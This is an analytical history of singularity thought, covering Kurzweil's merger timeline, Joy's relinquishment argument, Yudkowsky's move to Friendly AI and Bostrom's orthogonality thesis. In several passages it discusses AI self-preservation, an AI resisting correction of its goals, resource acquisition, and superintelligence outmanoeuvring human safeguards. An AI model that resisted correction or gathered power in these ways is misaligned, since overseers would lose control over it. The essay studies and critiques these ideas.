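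Kurzweil thought the task was manageable because the brain's initial design has to fit into the human genome. In *The Singularity*, an interview for the website Edge, he put the genome at 800 million bytes and estimated that removing its many repetitions would leave about 23 million, far less than an ordinary word processor takes up. The brain ends up much more complicated than that initial design because it wires itself partly at random and then learns from the world. He also cited the researcher Lloyd Watts, whose working software model of much of the human auditory system needed far less computing than the neurons it imitated.

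The genome argument limits how long the brain's recipe can be, but a short recipe can still be very hard to work out. Kurzweil's count of bytes also leaves out the living cell's machinery, which the genome needs to produce a brain. His argument makes it plausible that people can understand the brain, but gives little indication of how soon.

### The dated road to merger

Kurzweil presents merger as the next step in a history of six epochs, each of which builds on the information-processing methods of the one before. In the first epoch, atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. In the second, DNA stores the results of evolutionary trial and error. Brains that recognise patterns appear in the third, and technology in the fourth. The singularity begins in the fifth, when human technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads from Earth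 and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation.

The near future has a much tighter schedule. In the book and in Kurzweil's questions and answers, it runs roughly like this:

- Around 2010, supercomputers match the raw computing power of a human brain.
- By about 2020, a $1,000 computer does the same.
- By the mid-2020s, scientists have effective models of every region of the brain.
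- By the end of the 2020s, computers pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with one cannot tell it from a person.
- In the 2030s, after nanobots have entered the brain, the non-biological part of people's intelligence becomes the larger part.
- In 2045 comes the singularity. The non-biological intelligence created in that year alone is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

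Nanobots would carry out most of the merger. Doctors would inject them, or patients would swallow them, and billions would settle in the brain's capillaries and communicate with nearby neurons and with one another. They could replace the signals from the senses with those of a virtual world and add connections to the brain's own. Kurzweil preferred them to surgical implants because an implant sits in one or a few places, whereas nanobots could occupy billions. They could also receive new software, and they could leave if the person changed their mind. In the Edge interview he imagined multiplying the brain's hundred trillion connections by a million, and he stressed that he did not mean "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer.

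In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He still expected nanobots to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. The main change was in how he thought machines would become intelligent. By 2024 he could point to large neural networks that had learned from huge quantities of text, without anyone first copying the brain. His forecasts about AI have so far held up much better than his forecasts about devices in the brain.

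### Would the merged person be the same person?

Like Moravec, Kurzweil believes a person is a pattern. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water is always changing. But he was less sure than Moravec that this view guarantees survival.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and creates a new Ray in a computer. The new Ray shares his pattern and claims to be him. If the technicians then told the old Ray that they no longer needed his brain, this would not reassure him, because he would still be there and about to die. Kurzweil next imagines his neurons being replaced gradually, after which he and his friends all think he is the same man. Yet the result is the same as in the first story, with a non-biological Ray and the original gone. He points out that the body replaces its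 own particles all the time, so ordinary life may not be so different.

Kurzweil left the puzzle unsolved. It is less of a problem for the merger he mainly predicted, in which a living brain stays in place and gains new parts. But he also expected the biological part to become a tiny fraction of the whole and people eventually to move their minds to better hardware, so anyone who accepts his full forecast has to face the puzzle.

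### Why he sees no "us against them"

Kurzweil thinks humans and machines will not become opposing sides, partly because the boundary between them will disappear. He asks what difference would remain between a human brain expanded a trillionfold by implants and a computer designed from scans of a human brain and then expanded by the same factor. He also expects people to cross the boundary gradually, through new products that each look modest and useful, so there will be no single day when machines suddenly appear as something foreign.

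Kurzweil also argues that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because their intelligence comes from human civilisation. He defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, and a mind running on circuits can meet that definition.

These reasons support different conclusions. If a machine is part of my brain, I have some grounds for counting its thoughts as mine. But Kurzweil also expected many separate machines, which engineers would build using lessons from brains and which would not be part of anyone. Calling those machines human does not show how they will treat people, and humans have often treated one another badly. His remark that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us" applies only to machines that are part of someone's brain.

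Kurzweil does not assume that everyone will merge with machines. He told Edge that people who decline nanobots will hardly notice the singularity, because the machines will appear to them as friendly "transcendent servants" that meet all their needs. In both the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, he says that caring for biological humanity will take only "a trivial portion" of the new intelligence. The biological brains of ten billion people perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second in total, and that figure will barely change while non-biological computation keeps growing.

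He intended this partly as reassurance, since machines could look after people using almost none of their resources. But it also means that unenhanced people would have almost no influence on the world they lived in. Kurzweil raised this objection himself, in an imaginary conversation that he joins at the end of the book's first chapter. Molly, a woman from 2004, learns from George, a machine mind of 2048, that machines revere their biological heritage, and she concludes that she will be a revered pet. Kurzweil compares her preservation to the protection of the rain forest. When Molly points out how badly people have protected it, he replies that the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it would take almost no resources.

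Molly makes the stronger argument in this exchange. If supporting people takes few resources, the machines have one less reason to get rid of them, but that is no reason to keep them. Kurzweil assumes the machines will keep people out of reverence. On his argument, people who merge are therefore safe only as far as they remain part of the merged mind, and people who don't merge depend on the machines' goodwill.

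### Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed Kurzweil's forecasts but wrote the best-known early criticism of the future they described. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for Wired, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He dated his anxiety to a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998.

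Self-replication alarmed Joy most. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a tiny robot that copies itself can go on spreading, and making one may require knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Other technologists rejected the idea at once. A column in MIT Technology Review, *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do.

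Kurzweil's reply was more sympathetic. He agreed that the dangers were real, and on public panels he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies were a century away. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology would not arrive for a hundred years, Kurzweil answered that this was a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but that progress was accelerating and would cover the same ground in only 25 years.

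He disagreed about what to give up. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, a reply for the magazine Interactive Week, argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The 2001 essay gives his reasons in more detail:

- Giving up whole fields would abandon people who suffer from diseases that the same research might cure.
- Nanotechnology is not one project that a government could cancel. It is where thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller are heading.
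- A ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise and the responsible ones would lack the tools to build defences.
- Any company or country that stopped would lose out to its competitors.

Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment over a broad ban. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would agree not to build anything that could replicate itself in a natural environment. He also backed a proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle that replicating machines should have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them, so that the operators could stop the machines by cutting off access.

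Kurzweil's main evidence that people could manage the danger was their handling of computer viruses. Experts had feared that these harmful, self-replicating programs would wreck computer networks, but defences had kept the damage far below the networks' benefits. Kurzweil anticipated the reply that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He argued that this strengthened his case, because people release viruses more readily, and defend against them less urgently, when lives are not at stake.

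The comparison with computer viruses leaves out timing. Defenders learned to stop viruses by suffering attacks, studying them and issuing repairs. That works when each attack is survivable, but much less well against something that could kill millions of people before anyone understood it, which was the case that worried Joy. The argument about driving research underground is stronger, at least for work that a small team can do with cheap equipment. It is weaker for work that needs large, visible facilities, where governments could detect a breach.

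### Promise and peril in 2005

Kurzweil returned to the subject in the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR". GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he chiefly meant AI at or above human level. He said society should put "a few more stones on the defense side of the scale", and in the questions and answers about the book he described a defence for each technology.

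Kurzweil thought engineered viruses were the most urgent threat, because the tools to make them already existed and were more widespread than those needed for an atomic bomb. He had urged Congress to fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build a rapid-response system. Scientists would sequence a new virus quickly, design a drug that blocked its genes by RNA interference, and manufacture it at once. He expected self-replicating nanobots in a couple of decades and proposed an immune system of protective nanobots to fight them. He concluded that the protective ones would also have to replicate themselves to keep up. In time, he expected strong AI to provide a complete defence against dangerous nanotechnology.

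Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, Kurzweil answered that it would have to be a more intelligent AI. When asked what would happen if that AI were unfriendly too, he said that the more intelligent civilisation has historically prevailed, and he referred readers to his eighth chapter for an overall strategy. There he conceded that no purely technical safeguard would be enough, because a greater intelligence could always find a way round the precautions of a lesser one.

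These answers conflict. If the more intelligent side always prevails, people are safe only when the most intelligent AI is on their side. Scientists can build a rapid-response system after they identify a virus, but by Kurzweil's own rule it would be too late to build a defence against an AI that is already more intelligent than its makers. The makers would have to give it the right goals beforehand, and his plan for defence contains no method for doing so.

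## The early Singularity Institute: benevolence has to be designed

At the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out a method for making superintelligence benevolent, which Kurzweil's plan lacked. When the Institute opened in 2000, he had only recently concluded that such a method was necessary. In the late 1990s he had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, by almost any technical route, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to find out what is right and do it.

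### Speed as the meaning of life

Yudkowsky took up the cause after reading Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from 1998, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading its sentence about a point in history where extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

A few months later he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, a short message announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) explained that he wanted to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and therefore how futile it was to discuss life after the singularity. He offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. It was interim because he did not think people could work out the purpose of existence themselves. A greater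 mind might, so the useful thing to do in the meantime was to create one.

His argument that this could happen quickly is a short calculation, which the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) quoted from his website in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs as able as people do the research, each doubling also doubles the speed at which the researchers think. The first doubling after that takes two years. The next still takes two years of the researchers' time but only one year of ours, and the ones after that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would become infinite four years after machines matched people. Yudkowsky expected machines to match people in 2021.

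The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that research consists only of thinking. If each doubling also needs six months to make and test new chips, and faster thought cannot shorten this, the doubling time falls towards six months but never below it. Speed then grows exponentially, but it does not become infinite in a finite time. The calculation also assumes that each improvement is no harder to find than the last, which Good left open. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and each doubling would still take two years.

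Yudkowsky gave his main reason for hurrying in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He argued that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet, and he preferred superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. He also opposed delay because about 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all alive, to stay that way. Finally, he objected to bans for much the same reasons as Kurzweil, and opposed even a ban on nanotechnology, which he feared most.

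Yudkowsky (1999) made the same case more bluntly in a mailing list message, *Re: purpose of AIs*, writing that AI would end human history "before it gets ugly". He admitted that nobody knew what would come afterwards, but thought it would probably be better than leaving human minds in charge until they blew themselves up. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed reaching the Singularity by starting an open-source AI industry, and his announcement of the plan set a target date of 2010.

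If people will certainly build one of two dangerous things, it makes sense to build the less dangerous one first. But in this argument, superintelligence is less dangerous only because it can have a conscience. Without one, it could do everything a superweapon does and would be harder to stop. So the case for speed depended on his belief that intelligence leads to goodness.

### Why he expected intelligence to bring goodness

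Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that he had once been sure "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and he still thought this was probably true. He was less sure that the ethics of a superintelligence would look like kindness to us.

He argued that almost everyone who had reasoned about right and wrong in the past, including himself when younger, had got things wrong because they lacked arguments that other people have since discovered. He assumed that at least as many deep arguments remained undiscovered. If so, he thought, a better mind is likely to reach better conclusions about morality, as it is about physics, and he compared people who distrust its conclusions to a Neanderthal objecting to Socrates. He accepted that this could turn out badly for humanity. He wrote that superintelligences might break people up for their atoms and might be right to do so, in which case people who understood the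 issues as well as the superintelligences did would agree.

This is a good argument for expecting a superintelligence to know more about morality than people do, if there are moral truths to know. It does not show that the superintelligence would act on that knowledge.

By 1997 he also had an argument that he regarded as something close to a proof. He reconstructed it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of posts about his own past errors that he published in September 2008. It considers two cases:

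- Life has a meaning, and some actions are objectively right. A superintelligence will discover which ones they are and do them, so people ought to build one.
- Life has no meaning, and nothing is right or wrong. Building a superintelligence cannot be wrong either, so anyone deciding what to do can ignore this case.

Either way, nobody has a justified objection. He liked this argument because it left people nothing to fight over, and he thought it would be unbearably stupid to fight over the intelligence explosion.

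It omits the case in which some actions are right and a superintelligence knows which they are but does not care. Yudkowsky later traced the omission to a confusion. He had assumed, without noticing, that a right action is one that an argument could persuade any mind to take. By that definition, a superintelligence would automatically do what is right. But there may be no action that every possible mind would find compelling, in which case no action would count as right, however much people care about what happens to them.

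### The doubt about a meaningless world

He first doubted the second case in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He could answer that in a meaningless world nothing makes it right to respect what people want. But he saw that these people would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wishes. The conflict he thought he had argued away would then exist in the present, and could delay the work even if life did have a meaning.

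Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Institute. Atkins would presumably prefer to stay alive whatever the truth about the meaning of life, and Yudkowsky did not want him to fund something he would regret.

So he began to work out a fallback morality, a set of goals for an AI to follow if pure reasoning gave it none. He saw this as patching a small hole in a sound theory, but it forced him for the first time to describe goodness in terms a programmer could build into a machine, rather than rely on the machine to find it. He had earlier found clever reasons to avoid working through such details. He later wrote that his motives at this stage hardly mattered, because doing that work made him better at the problem.

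### *Creating Friendly AI*

In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted Friendly AI to work for every system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This included systems far beyond human ability, because he expected a self-improving AI to reach that level quickly.

That requirement means designers cannot rely on the AI being too limited to cause trouble, or on its believing something false, because both safeguards fail as the AI learns. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could contain a superintelligence by force. Vinge had thought the same, and had turned to raising human intelligence instead. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that wants to be good, so that it would not need to be contained.

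Yudkowsky's approach differs from a list of prohibitions like Asimov's. A rule that no AI may ever kill a human is attractive because an exception might become a loophole. But he raised the case of a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who knowingly asks for it. The rule would forbid the injection regardless of the patient's condition or wishes. He also thought that the fear of loopholes comes from picturing the AI as a reluctant servant that searches its orders for a way out. Evolution made people selfish, and he saw no reason why an AI would be selfish unless its design made it so.

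He illustrated the alternative with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. If the Dexters program an AI to send cars to the right and the left is safer, the AI will keep following its instructions and people will keep dying. An AI whose goal is to reduce accidents can look at the evidence and switch to the left.

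Yudkowsky wanted this to work however large the mistake. A perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them were. If someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a completely different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match.

He proposed that the AI treat its current goals as an approximation of what its programmers were trying to convey, and treat what they say and do as evidence about it. This changes how the AI responds to correction. A machine whose goal is simply to send cars to the right has a reason to stop anyone who tries to alter it, because afterwards it would send fewer cars to the right. If it instead treats "right" as its best guess so far, it has a reason to consider the correction.

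The design reduces the problem but does not remove it. The Dexters' AI can discover that it is on the wrong side of the road only because it already cares about accidents. Similarly, an AI can find errors in its goals only if it has a standard for what counts as an error, and its builders have to get that standard right, or close enough that the AI can repair the rest. Yudkowsky no longer hoped that any intelligent mind would discover what is good, only that a carefully built one would.

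Yudkowsky remained quite optimistic. He thought that success could have arbitrarily large benefits, though he now added that failure could do arbitrarily large harm. He also thought that designers might not have to compromise. Sceptics often described an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it knows that this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement could make it too. His reply addresses an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but an AI could also understand what people would think and still want the proof more. Designers have to prevent that through the goals they give it.

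His views on strategy had barely changed. The 2001 work lists regulation and relinquishment among the policies with negative effects. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another 2008 post, he recalled that he had regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. This let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, without asking what else depended on the old belief. The Institute dropped the open-source plan but still meant to start writing an AI as soon as it had enough money. Looking back, he thought he should have stopped completely, because he had discovered that AI could be dangerous and his whole strategy assumed that it could not.

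### The step he gave up

Yudkowsky described the final change in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), but warned that he was no longer sure of the dates. In 2002 he still imagined AI as an improved human mind. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed this out, Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would be too hard for engineers to understand while they were building it.

The change came from a science fiction story he was trying to write about a physical effect that forces particular outcomes to happen. He compared this effect, which does not think and did not evolve, with human intelligence and natural selection, and realised that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

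Like Moravec's robots, an AI of this kind has a model of the world that predicts outcomes and a scoring rule, called a utility function, that ranks them. It takes whichever possible action has the highest expected score. Improving the model makes the AI more effective but does not change the scoring rule. With a different rule, the same AI would steer towards a different future just as skilfully.

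He then reexamined his 1997 design and saw that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. Roughly speaking, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. An AI still looking for its purpose can prepare for almost any purpose by gathering resources, and if its design never specifies what would count as finding that purpose, it keeps gathering them.

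Yudkowsky still believed that superintelligence was coming and could be wonderful, but he no longer believed that a mind's intelligence implied its goodness.

In the comments under the post, a reader called Roko objected that many minds, including his own, do not work by scoring outcomes and maximising the score, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to end up that way. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not tidy maximisers. The objection does not refute Yudkowsky's main conclusion that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because a single possible superintelligence with worthless goals is enough to establish it. It is a stronger objection to the further assumption that any AI people build will be a maximiser.

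Yudkowsky (2004) next proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He still called it an AI but thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The Institute's purpose changed as his views did. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, an event that Yudkowsky had wanted in 1996 to bring about as fast as possible.

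### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom stated the general principle in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end.

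The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. In the same paper Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals lead a mind to the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping its final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A superintelligence with an odd goal would therefore be dangerous, because it would want the same matter and energy that people need.

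One reason the thesis is plausible is that a single change would make a benevolent superintelligence as harmful as it was helpful. If it picked the plan with the lowest score instead of the highest, it could still predict and plan as well as before. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls a less mechanical example from Yudkowsky's fiction, an alien species that eats its own conscious, suffering children. The aliens have reflected on the practice and could change it, but they endorse it.

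These examples illustrate the thesis but don't prove it, because they assume that such minds could exist. Philosophers who reject the thesis think something is wrong with the descriptions of these minds. According to *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a commentary on Carlsmith's essays, Carlsmith regards the most substantive challenge as non-naturalist moral realism, the view that there are moral truths beyond the facts about nature. If minds can grasp these truths by reasoning, intelligent beings should converge on them, as two civilisations that never met would agree about prime numbers.

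Human history offers some evidence for this. People have come to care about foreigners, slaves and animals partly because of arguments. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that reason is a better explanation than natural selection for why thoughtful people accept a duty of impartial concern for everyone. Natural selection cannot explain it, they argued, because such concern does little for one's genes. If people with evolved biases can reason their way to impartial concern, a far better reasoner without those biases might reach it sooner. Kantians add that recognizing a duty is enough to move a fully rational being to act on it.

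Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argued that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass people relies on human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to question one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis relies only on skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with only that skill might never become a superintelligence, and a machine with general intelligence might see that its goal is pointless.

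The weak point in all these replies is the assumption that an AI that sees what is good will also want it. An AI could examine its goal of making paperclips thoroughly, but it needs some standard to judge the goal by. If it cares only about making paperclips, it will keep the goal, because giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. The people who argued their way to wider concern already had some sympathy for others that the arguments could extend. A Kantian can say that a machine that cares only about paperclips is not fully rational, and Bostrom can accept that, because the ability to predict and plan is enough to make it dangerous.

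Müller and Cannon have a stronger case if nobody can build a general intelligence with such a narrow standard. Perhaps any process that gives a machine a wide understanding of the world also gives it a mixture of concerns to weigh against one another. That depends on how engineers make minds, so reasoning about which minds are possible cannot settle it.

The thesis is also more modest than some of the warnings that people have based on it. It is about what is possible, so it does not imply that machines will probably have bad goals, and engineers do not pick goals at random. It does remove the guarantee that a superintelligence will have good goals. Moral realists could restore that guarantee only if superintelligences would act on moral truth, would discover it before they could do serious damage, and would find that it favours keeping people alive. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2000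 that moral truth might not favour this.

### What this does to the hope of merger

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors". He listed AI, brain-computer interfaces and changes to the brain as ways to do this, and thought the first enhanced humans or artificial minds might last only months or days before they created something better. At the time he believed that every superintelligence would do what is right, so it made little difference whether enhanced humans or artificial minds came first.

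Once he gave up that belief, the two routes were no longer equivalent. A person who becomes a superintelligence starts out with human loyalties and affections, whereas a machine starts out with whatever goals its makers managed to give it. This favors merger, but only if merged people become superintelligent first. If the intelligence explosion is fast, the first mind to go through it could gain enough of a lead to decide whether anyone else follows, including people who want to merge with machines.

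A Friendly superintelligence would presumably allow humans to merge with machines. Yudkowsky described one that might act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and people under its protection could enhance or upload themselves whenever they liked. In that future, merger is a benefit of having solved the problem of the AI's goals, not a means of solving it.

He also had a reason to doubt that enhanced people would come first. Alongside the 1996 essay he had published a page on what he called Algernon's Law, which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. This counts against Vinge's expectation that improving the brain would be easier than building a mind from nothing. But it doesn't rule enhancement out, because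 a change that required too much food for our ancestors might have no important drawback for a modern person, and attaching a computer to the brain was never possible through evolution. Years later Yudkowsky came to recommend human augmentation as a safer course than building superintelligence.

Starting out human also does not settle what an enhanced person will end up wanting. Someone who can rewrite her own brain can change what she cares about, by accident or on purpose, and if intelligence does not produce good goals, becoming more intelligent will not restore the values she lost.

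The emphasis on the first superintelligence assumes that one mind pulls far ahead. If many systems improved at about the same pace, the future would depend on the goals of many minds and the bargains they struck. People who had merged with machines might be able to compete with the others, but a bargain among machines would protect people only if some of the machines cared about them or people still had something to offer.

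## The Singularity Summits, Singularity University and the split

From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil spoke there about merging with machines. Yudkowsky, who by then thought that a badly designed superintelligence would wipe out humanity, often spoke there too. They could appear at the same event because both believed that machines would surpass people, probably within decades, and few others took that idea seriously. By early 2013 the Institute had sold the conference, along with its own name and web address, to Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had helped to found.

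### An institute meant to build the first superintelligence

According to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in a 2001 announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the Institute would "directly implement the Singularity" by developing a seed AI, a program that can understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first mind beyond the human level.

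The founders had few resources. In 2001 the Institute began developing Flare, a programming language for the project, but cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area early in 2005. Its most important new supporter was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. He led a fundraising drive that matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and joined the Institute's board of advisors in February 2006.

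The first Summit took place at Stanford University three months later, on 13 May. Accounts differ over who founded it. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) credits the Institute, while Singularity University (2012) credits Kurzweil and Thiel. In the Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), Emerson said he had created it. These claims are easy to reconcile, because the Institute's staff organised the event, Thiel helped to pay for it, and Kurzweil was its best-known speaker.

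### Both camps on one stage

The organisers invited critics as well as believers. The 2006 speakers included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler and More, along with Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who had argued against re-engineering human beings.

The second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, drew about 600 people at $50 a ticket. Bailey (2007) reported on it for the magazine Reason in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* Kurzweil, speaking by video link, predicted that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain, and that AI would arrive before 2030. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, said AI would almost certainly take less than ten years.

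Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating. He pointed out that global GDP had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration. Kurzweil answered that his forecasts were generally about information technology, and that GDP figures don't capture improvements in quality. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far better iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. This is a good reply about computers, but it doesn't address life expectancy. He also gives up much of his 2001 claim that the law of accelerating returns covers all technology.

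The speakers who worried about AI mostly talked about its goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent. Whatever its final goal, it would try to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and find creative new ways to achieve that goal. Its drive to acquire resources would make it a dangerous competitor for people. Bostrom made a very similar argument five years later in the paper that named the orthogonality thesis.

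Omohundro's remedy was to teach AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion. In his talk, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the values the ancient Greeks would have given their AIs, which poses a difficulty for any simple version of this remedy. Bailey concluded that AIs with those values would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave rights to women.

Voss was much more cheerful. He asked the audience to imagine AIs doing the work of 100,000 PhD scientists on ageing around the clock, and he thought each person might have a superintelligent assistant to help with moral choices. Bailey wondered whether he could ignore the "suggestions" of an assistant much cleverer than he was. People who hope to merge with AI by using it constantly have the same problem, because they may have the final say but contribute little to the decision.

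The Summits grew after that. Vinge and Kurzweil both spoke in San Jose in 2008. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that more than 800 people came to the 2009 Summit at the 92nd Street Y in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel, Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers. Singularity Summit's *Thinking About Thinking* (2009), the press release for that year, described the conference as "devoted to the better understanding of increasing intelligence and accelerating change", which covered both Yudkowsky's subject and Kurzweil's. In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year. The Summit was attracting about 1,000 people by December 2012, according to a notice from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory that Institute staff were visiting.

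Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Institute's last Summit, in October 2012, where Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute directly challenged his kind of forecasting. Armstrong presented a study, written with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Many put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were made in the 1950s or the 2000s, and experts seemed to do no better than anyone else. The Singularity Institute later attached a warning that an error in the dataset had affected the findings, so the study is weak evidence against Kurzweil. But it shows that by 2012 the Singularity Institute was advising its supporters to treat every date for AI with great caution, including dates like those that made Kurzweil famous.

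### Kurzweil's place at the Institute

Kurzweil also had a formal connection with the Institute, though a looser one than his titles suggest. Joshua Fox (2013) wrote in *The Singularity Wars*, a history of both organisations posted on LessWrong, that Kurzweil served on the Institute's board in varying capacities until 2010. Under the essay, Fox said he had taken the dates, 2007 to 2010, from Wikipedia.

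Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, replied that Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting. Muehlhauser had joined the Institute only in 2011, so he was relying on the minutes rather than memory. He thought that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of his nominal term.

In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described Kurzweil as an adviser to the Institute. Goertzel advised both the Institute and the University, and had earlier been the Institute's director of research. On his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2010), he explained why he rejected what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a proven way of making it friendly will almost certainly bring about the end of humanity. The disagreement over risk therefore existed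 within the Institute's own circle as well as between that circle and Kurzweil's.

### Three schools

At the 2007 Summit, and in an essay later that month, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people were using "singularity" for three separate ideas. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim:

- **Accelerating change**, which he associated with Kurzweil. The core claim is the one behind his law, that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.
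- **The event horizon**, Vinge's idea. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world containing greater minds will be different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can know what a mind smarter than their own would do, which makes the future after that point absolutely unpredictable.
- **The intelligence explosion**, which he traced to Good and held himself. The core claim is Good's feedback loop, widened to include people who use technology to improve their own intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

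The strong claim about an explosion is an answer to the question Good left open, with the gain from each step set above one.

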